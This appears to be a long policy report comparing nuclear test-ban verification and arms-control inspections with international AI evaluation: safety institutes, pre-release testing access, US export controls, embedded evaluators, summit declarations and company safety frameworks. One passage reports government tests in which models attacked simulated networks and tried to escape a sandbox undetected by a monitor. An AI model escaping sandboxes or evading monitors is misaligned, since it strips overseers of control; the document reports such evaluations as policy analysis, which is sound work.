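Three of the four technologies detect an explosion's energy and locate its source. An underground test sends out seismic waves that reach different stations at different times. If a wave travels at about 8 kilometres a second and arrives at one station 10 seconds before another, its source is about 80 kilometres closer to the first. With several stations, analysts can work out where the waves came from. Hydroacoustic stations do the same for explosions in the oceans, where sound travels very far, and infrasound stations do so for explosions in the atmosphere.

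Earthquakes and mining blasts also shake the ground. Explosions tend to produce strong compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Analysts can often use this difference to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but only radioactive material can show that the explosion was nuclear rather than chemical. Deep rock traps most of the particles from an underground test, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can leak out. Radionuclide stations sample the air for it, and analysts use weather data to trace where the air came from. Factories that make medical isotopes release xenon too, so the organization also has to measure the normal background level. It has moved portable detectors around Japan to do this.

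The CTBTO says that every station adds a digital signature to its data and that its equipment has devices that reveal tampering. This allows one government to trust readings from a station on another's soil. The data travel to Vienna in nearly real time over a private network. Computers there combine the readings into a list of possible events, which analysts review. The organization then sends the raw data and its analysis to the signatories, and the traffic averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. It leaves each government to judge from this shared record whether anyone has broken the treaty.

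### A North Korean test

The sensors detected North Korea's third nuclear test, on 12 February 2013, although the country had not signed the treaty and hosted no stations. Just before 03:00 Universal Time, an explosion at its Punggye-ri test site sent out seismic waves with a magnitude of 4.9. Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the explosion. The organization sent governments a first estimate of the time, place and magnitude in little more than an hour, before North Korea had announced the test.

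The seismic data pointed to an explosion at a known test site but could not establish that it was nuclear. Radioactive gas first turned up in April, 55 days after the explosion, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected two forms of xenon. They decay at different speeds, so the ratio between them indicates when they were produced, and it was consistent with a nuclear explosion on the date of the test. Weather models showed that the gas could have come from the North Korean site.

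The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network detected all six of the nuclear tests North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The network did not need North Korea's permission to detect them. Detection did not stop the tests, because monitoring only lets other governments learn what has happened and leaves the response to them.

### A network without a treaty in force

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, which Putin justified as matching the American position. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported in September 2026 that a 179th country had recently ratified, and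 that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force.

The sensors run anyway because the signatories separately set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to have the monitoring system ready on the day the treaty takes effect. Building and testing the system means operating it, so the commission has "provisionally" operated it for decades. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the commission, told EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*, "We're basically operating the network … as if we were into force." All 187 signatories belong to the commission and receive the data, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Russia remained a signatory when it revoked its ratification, so it kept its seat, its stations and its access to everyone else's readings.

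The network's record of survival needs an important qualification, because the United States and Russia have both refused the legal duty but still take part in the monitoring. In 2025 the organization trained Russian station operators at Dubna and was renewing equipment at Norilsk and other Russian sites. China gained a newly certified infrasound station that year. On 5 October 2026, the organization certified a station at an American base in Antarctica, the last infrasound station the United States had committed to build. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes how a team took about 8 tons of instruments and supplies there by sea. The same group runs 21 other stations around the world.

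Governments also use the network for purposes unrelated to nuclear weapons. Twenty-two states have agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings, and its radionuclide stations can track fallout from an accident such as the one at Fukushima, as Global Issues' *CTBTO's Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) noted. These uses give a country like Peru, which signed its tsunami agreement in 2025, a reason to keep paying for the network regardless of what the United States or Russia does.

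The network costs little by military standards. Its 2025 budget was $139.31 million, and its total since 1997 is about $3.1 billion, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Trump's first administration requested $31.0 million for it for the 2018 fiscal year, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*. That amount would cover about 22 per cent of the 2025 budget. The United States also gives software and equipment. Experts from 25 countries' data centres have been testing American software that the organization plans to use to analyse events.

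If the United States stopped paying, the damage to the network could resemble that at the World Health Organization, which lost a similar share of its income. The network would have little room to absorb the loss, because its members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms and many stations have equipment past its intended life. Even without a cut, the primary seismic stations delivered only about 88 per cent of their data in 2024.

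Host countries can also switch stations off. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea, several radionuclide stations in Russia stopped transmitting, though they later resumed. Other countries' stations could partly fill the gap because the wind carries particles across borders, but a station close to the source usually collects a stronger sample.

### The disputed signal from Lop Nur

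On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States submitted his speech (DiNanno, 2026) as an official document of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), published in *Arms Control Today*, called the test accusation the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

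American officials later gave a time of 09:18 Universal Time and a magnitude of about 2.75, which is very weak. Seismic magnitudes are logarithmic, so the waves from North Korea's 2013 test were roughly 140 times as large. According to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, a test-ban network station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal.

The organization first replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. These events were far smaller, and the data could not establish their cause.

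China's ambassador in Vienna had already cited the first reply as evidence that the accusation was false, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But a system with a threshold of 500 tonnes can't rule out a smaller test. The public data don't establish the American claim either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a small signal from the region with the strong compressional waves typical of an explosion. It noted, however, that earthquakes can look similar when most of the evidence comes from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

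The American theory is that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. In an ordinary test the bomb sits tightly against the rock, but in a chamber the air gap between them weakens the shock wave that reaches the rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which estimated that a chamber in hard rock could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. The most effective decoupling on record reduced the apparent size 70-fold, but that was in a salt dome, and China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur.

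A state could learn something useful from tests this small. The National Academies thought that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety checks and with designing simple low-yield weapons, and that larger ones could help improve more advanced designs. A state that tried to hide such tests would still risk detection. Liang cites researchers at an American weapons laboratory who say that sensors can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tonnes, perhaps down to a few tons, near a site where earlier tests left records for comparison.

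The treaty provides a way to settle such a dispute. Members could ask China to explain the signal and then send inspectors to drill, measure and sample the ground. But as VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, noted when discussing this case, members gain these powers only when the treaty enters into force. Nine more states must ratify it first, including the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which denies it. Six years after the event, inspectors would also find less evidence than they would have in 2020.

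By then the ban itself was under strain. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States, which had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. Russia also threatened to resume, and the UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that any new test could set off another arms race (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The network would easily detect a large American or Russian test, which the government responsible would probably announce anyway, but the ban would still have failed.

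The United States has meanwhile kept investing in its own detection. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and recorded the results with seismometers, infrasound sensors, gas samplers and other instruments. The aim was to learn to recognise a decoupled nuclear test, according to the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). Better national sensors would make the United States more confident in its accusations, but other governments would find their data less persuasive than data from a shared network with tamper-proofed stations.

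### Two parties and one exit

Open Skies still had 32 members after two left, but New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, had only two members in total. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile chosen at short notice. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the data the treaty required, and the United States then withheld much of its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the day before DiNanno accused China.

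When one party to a two-party treaty refuses inspections, they stop on both sides, because the other party has no reason to keep admitting inspectors if it can't send its own. No third country can take over the visits. Each side can still monitor the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite, but satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

### Access and signals

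When a state leaves an access arrangement, its territory can no longer be inspected once its withdrawal takes effect. The bargain also gets worse for the remaining members if they accepted inspection in order to inspect that state. Open Skies failed this way, and the loss of territory mattered more than the budget or the aircraft. After the United States left, Russia could no longer observe the territory it most wanted to see. Russia then left too, which removed the territory that almost all the other members wanted to see.

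Seismic waves cross borders, so a state that leaves a network of sensors remains within range of its neighbours' stations. The station in Kazakhstan would have recorded the signal from Lop Nur whatever China's status under the treaty, just as stations in dozens of countries recorded North Korea's tests. States therefore have less reason to leave in order to hide something, and the others lose less by staying.

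But this protection covers only activities that give off a strong signal, and most of the conduct that reviews examine does not. Bribery gives off no signal that sensors can detect, and satellites show only the outside of an AI data center. Even nuclear explosions, whose signals are among the strongest humans produce, are too small for the sensors below a certain size, and then only a visit can settle whether a test took place. In October 2026, eight months after accusing China of a nuclear test based on a faint seismic signal, the Trump administration was pressing Beijing to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

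## The international network of AI safety institutes

Evaluators have to run a frontier AI model to find out what it can do, and if the developer keeps it on private servers, they need the developer's cooperation. Nine governments and the European Union have institutes or offices for this work, and since 2024 these have belonged to a network that the United States helped set up. The network would probably survive a US exit, but its members' access to American models is much less secure because it depends on the companies and on what the US government allows them to do.

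### A network without a treaty

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and tries to improve the tests. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched an international network of these institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the statement as the network's founding document. Italy and Germany had signed it and were possible members, but in September the US government confirmed that Kenya would take the last open place.

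The institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The mission statement they issued there (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) names Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member. The United States became the first chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) by ANSI, which coordinates American industrial standards.

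The Network has no treaty, dues or means of enforcement. Under the bribery convention, foreign officials visit member countries to review them, but the Network doesn't review how its members supervise AI companies. Its members try to agree on how to test models, and each institute then runs its own tests. An American exit could therefore harm the shared work on methods, the testing of American models, or both.

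### Joint tests

The institutes need common methods because two testers can get very different scores from the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 30 per cent of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 30 per cent success rate. Another that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 83 per cent, because the chance of five failures in a row is about 17 per cent.

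The Network met this kind of problem in its first joint exercise. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They didn't need Meta's help, because anyone could download the model. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make false statements about a text it was given. Small differences in method affected the results. The Network released the findings at its launch, along with a joint statement on risk assessment, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses the US institute.

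A second exercise, in early 2025, focused on languages. The third dealt with agents, which are AI systems that plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published under the Network's current initials, NAAIMES, reports that this exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly meant to develop ways of testing agents, so it gives little guidance on which models are safe. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, which suggests that the Network can organise technical work without American leadership.

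### Dropping "safety" from the name

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a meeting in San Diego in December, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development".

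In February 2026, the members published what they had agreed. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, including that evaluators should state in advance what they want to measure, report how uncertain their results are, and take account of different languages and cultures. It also lists five open questions, one of which is whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

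In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for evaluators outside government. It still lists the United States as a member. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators decide what to measure, choose an existing set of questions, and check that the questions are not too easy and are unlikely to have appeared in the tested model's training data. It also recommends comparing a sample of the automated grades with human ones.

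Much of the guidance concerns "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task only because the evaluator worded the request badly. The Network therefore allows evaluators to word requests differently for different models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but wants them to score every model by the same criteria.

The document excludes most of the tests that bear directly on serious harm. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. Members planned to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International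 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network does not seem to have announced another meeting since.

The new name can look like a retreat from safety, and the guidance somewhat supports that view. It presents evaluation mainly as a way to help governments and businesses adopt AI with confidence, and one of its examples is an employer deciding how strictly software should filter job applicants.

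But the change may also have been necessary to keep the United States in the Network. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name, and within weeks of the San Diego meeting it ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. Yet it hosted that meeting and remained a member. In a statement that February, NIST (2026) noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The administration would have had little reason to stay involved if it had seen the Network as a safety campaign.

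This explanation is partly a guess, since no public document shows that Washington demanded the new name, but it fits the record better. The Network was already technical in 2024, when its mission statement described the members as "technical organisations" and its first exercise was about method. Its members also kept testing for serious dangers, as the British reports of December 2026 show. They gave up the prospect of deciding together which results should delay a release. Barrett's model of climate agreements would predict this, since a large group tends to hold together when it asks little of its members.

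### What an American exit would remove

Money would be the smallest loss if a powerful member left, because the Network, unlike the WHO, has no common budget. Each government pays for its own institute. The Network announced more than $11 million in funding at its launch, but that was for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and recordings.

The Network would lose few evaluators if the United States left. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, describes the American body as "tiny". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has written that the British institute has more capacity overall.

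The Seoul document builds on an American draft, CAISI's guidance on automated tests (NIST AI 800-2), and refers readers to it for details that the Seoul document omits, including how to test agents. If the United States left, the other members could keep using that draft because it is public, but they would have to write the next one themselves.

The Network's other members may have to work without American contributions even if the United States stays. By November 2026 the American body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The body had also acquired another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The series of posts that Network members published in 2026 on the questions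 left open in San Diego came from Canada, the European Union, France and Singapore, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the contribution from Canada's industry department, ISED. The Network has no rules about contributing, so the United States can remain a member and contribute nothing.

The United States has a reason to stay in the Network. American companies sell their models in the other members' markets, and guidance based on an American draft is likely to suit those companies better than guidance written without one. The United States has a similar interest in the Financial Action Task Force, but it would lose less influence by leaving the Network, because nobody has to follow the Network's guidance.

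The other members would also lose a partner with access to the leading American developers. The American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later that year it and the British institute jointly tested new models from both companies. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. All these agreements are between the American government and the companies, so they could continue if the United States left the Network, but the other members would have no right to the results.

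American testing is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it.

### How Britain tests American models

The British institute has its own arrangements with American companies. In its 2026 tests, models attacked "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks, among other tasks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

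AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, but the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) appeared a day later and draws on tests that the institute ran on models before their release, including Claude Mythos 5.2. In one experiment, models tried to get out of a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. Of the attempts it did make in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from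 the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The institute also tested a model code-named DERWENT and did not disclose its maker.

An ordinary customer could not have run these tests. AISI had versions of the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. A tester with only the public version would often have measured how well a model refuses to attack a network, and learned less about whether it could carry out the attack.

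British law doesn't oblige the companies to provide any of this, and the memoranda of understanding the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not binding. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The European Union has more legal power, since its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the European market. But a company can avoid evaluation by keeping a model out of Europe, and no European law can compel the US government to allow an export.

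### Washington's power to stop it

The American government can quickly cut off foreign access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

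Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains the two legal grounds the Commerce Department gave for the controls. One was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

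Mayer Brown considers both uses unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power. A rule about particular hostile countries is also an odd basis for restricting everyone from Canadians to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

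These objections might win in court, but they would do little to help a foreign institute. A pre-release test is useful for only a few weeks, and a company that depends on good relations with Washington is unlikely to defy an order while judges consider it. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump put its chances at zero, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House noted in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

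A developer can also withhold access without being ordered to. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which it had never done before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic announced that the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. It gave no public reason for leaving out AISI.

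British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist under pressure from the Trump administration, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, called the episode "just the start of what is to come". McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see foreign institutes' requests for early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. TNW suggested watching Anthropic's next launch, and AISI received the next model in the series, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

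September therefore looks like an exception so far. But Britain regained its access because Anthropic chose to restore it, and could lose it again in the same way. Researchers at the University of Surrey advised mid-sized countries to negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would bind Washington more than the present arrangements do, although a determined president could probably still leave it.

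If American access ended, AISI and the other institutes could still test open-weight models, including the best Chinese ones, without anyone's permission. By Raschka's measure, those models were about three months behind the best publicly available models in December 2026. Three months is a long time for a government preparing its defences. Less than eight months after AISI tested the first model that could break into a weakly defended network, it tested models that broke into the hardest one every time.

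### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work directly with AI companies rather than through a government. After several frontier AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. The letter asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to give them full control over what they write. Under its conditions, evaluators would accept no payment that depends on their findings, and could examine both the models and how the company trains, deploys and oversees them.

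In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

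These arrangements come closer to a review of conduct than anything the Network does. Someone inside the company may learn whether managers postponed a launch after a bad test result, which an institute that receives only the model cannot see. But access doesn't guarantee useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states, and readers can't judge how important a passage was if the company has removed it. The OpenAI agreements meet the letter's request for several organisations better than Anthropic's does, because Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access.

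| Route to a model | Whose consent it needs | Could Washington block it? |
|---|---|---|
| British institute tests an unreleased American model | The company's | Yes, at least for a time |
| American institute tests an American model | The company's | Yes, because it controls the institute |
| Assessors work inside an American company | The company's | Yes, at least for foreign assessors |
| Any institute tests a published open-weight model | Nobody's | No, once people have copies |

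An American exit from the Network would not affect the embedded assessors, who have no connection with it, but an export order could. The June order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, so similar wording would presumably exclude foreign assessors working alongside them. The assessors also can't fully replace a government institute. AISI can choose its questions with British networks in mind and take secret findings to the officials who defend those networks. METR and the other assessors work on terms they have agreed with the companies, and other governments learn mainly what the assessors publish.

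## AI summits, company commitments and the shared scientific report

A test can show that a model can break into a network, but someone still has to decide whether that result should delay the model's release. Governments first discussed this question together at a summit in 2023. At the next one, in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for their own models. The United States refused to sign the third summit's declaration, then signed the fourth's, which required almost nothing on safety. Most of the companies published their rules anyway, though several have since weakened them.

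### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported its declaration. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks better. They also resolved to develop policies based on those risks and to support shared research. No government promised to test a model or withhold one from release.

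A smaller group of ten countries and the EU also met AI companies at Bletchley to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, and China was not among them.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, along with the statement of intent that led to the network of AI safety institutes. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, which is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They gave examples of severe risks, such as a model helping terrorists make biological weapons or evading human oversight. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model would be too risky without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not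 join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

No later summit declaration has included an agreed threshold, which would have given governments a common basis for deciding when a test result was bad enough to delay a release.

### The refusal in Paris

The French summit opened in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. France used the event largely to attract investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The declaration contained little about dangerous models. The Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quoted a passage in which governments made it a priority to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including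 China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The American government did not immediately explain its refusal. CSIS cites reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", but the declaration imposed no binding rules.

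Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite, that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and paid too little attention to difficult questions about national security, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. A British industry group welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

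Britain's explanation is plausible, since it renamed its own institute to emphasize security that same month. The government may also, or instead, have wanted to please Washington. Either way, the American refusal led at most one other prominent country to withhold its signature.

### Whether New Delhi traded text for signatures

The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at India's summit in February 2026, and China signed too. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organizations had signed, but the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development.

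| Document | Signatories | United States | China | Main point on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm is possible, and understanding the risks is urgent |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not join | Governments will work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Refused | Signed | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
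| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries and two organizations | Signed | Signed | Security matters, and industry-led voluntary measures are important |

The New Delhi declaration is much weaker than Bletchley's. In 2023 governments called a better understanding of the risks "especially urgent", while in 2026 they noted that a better understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi text. In six places the governments "take note" of a voluntary project or document, such as a playbook on training workers, without committing to anything.

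The weaker wording probably made it easier for the United States to sign, but the Paris declaration had no safety rules to remove. Changes to the language that Washington reportedly disliked in Paris may have mattered more. The New Delhi text omits the word "inclusive" and refers to respect for national sovereignty.

There is no sign that governments weakened the security paragraph at the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already contained the paragraph word for word. Any bargaining over it must have happened earlier, and India may simply have written what it wanted. India's priorities were access to AI and economic development, which also appealed to the many countries without frontier developers. The United States and China both backed the strong warning in the Bletchley text, so such a warning doesn't necessarily drive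 either of them away.

Companies made separate promises in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI, which would help governments study jobs and productivity, and to improve testing in different languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments", but neither would keep a dangerous model off the market. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

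### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit, are much more specific than any of the governments' declarations. The first sixteen companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

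Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Meta's framework, for example, treats the fully automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network as a catastrophic outcome. Each company would also assess how close its models were to the thresholds, explain which safeguards would keep the risks below them, and set out what it would do if a model crossed one. It would not develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

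The companies' commitments were stricter than anything governments had agreed to, but the companies kept control of every step. They chose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they publicly explained why. They had to describe how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking them. No government or other body was responsible for judging whether a company had kept its commitments.

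China's government had stayed out of the Seoul agreement. In December 2024, however, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments in similar language, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute. The companies promised to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can and cannot do.

### Who published a framework

Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the week or so before the deadline of 10 February 2025. Shortly afterwards The Midas Project (2025), an American group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise. The group's test was stricter than whether a company had published anything, since Meta had a framework and xAI had a draft.

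*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and NVIDIA had joined the commitments after the summit. Six other companies had promised a framework but published none: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The paper lists IBM and Samsung in neither group.

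The twelve companies include the leading American developers, so coverage is good in the country that matters most, but it is poor in China. None of the twelve is Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model, does not appear among the signatories either.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the French nonprofit SaferAI, also assessed what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 25 per cent for a few details and up to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. A company that "may consider" a step scored lower than one that "will" take it. The researchers then took a weighted average in each of four areas, which count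 equally towards the total. Anthropic, for instance, scored 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance, or 34 overall.

That was the highest score. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

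The low scores partly reflect the demanding standard, because nuclear safety had decades to develop. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi company G42. The frameworks' vagueness about the central promise made in Seoul is more troubling than the totals. Most companies qualified major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would make the final decision. An outsider could seldom tell from such a framework whether a company had broken it.

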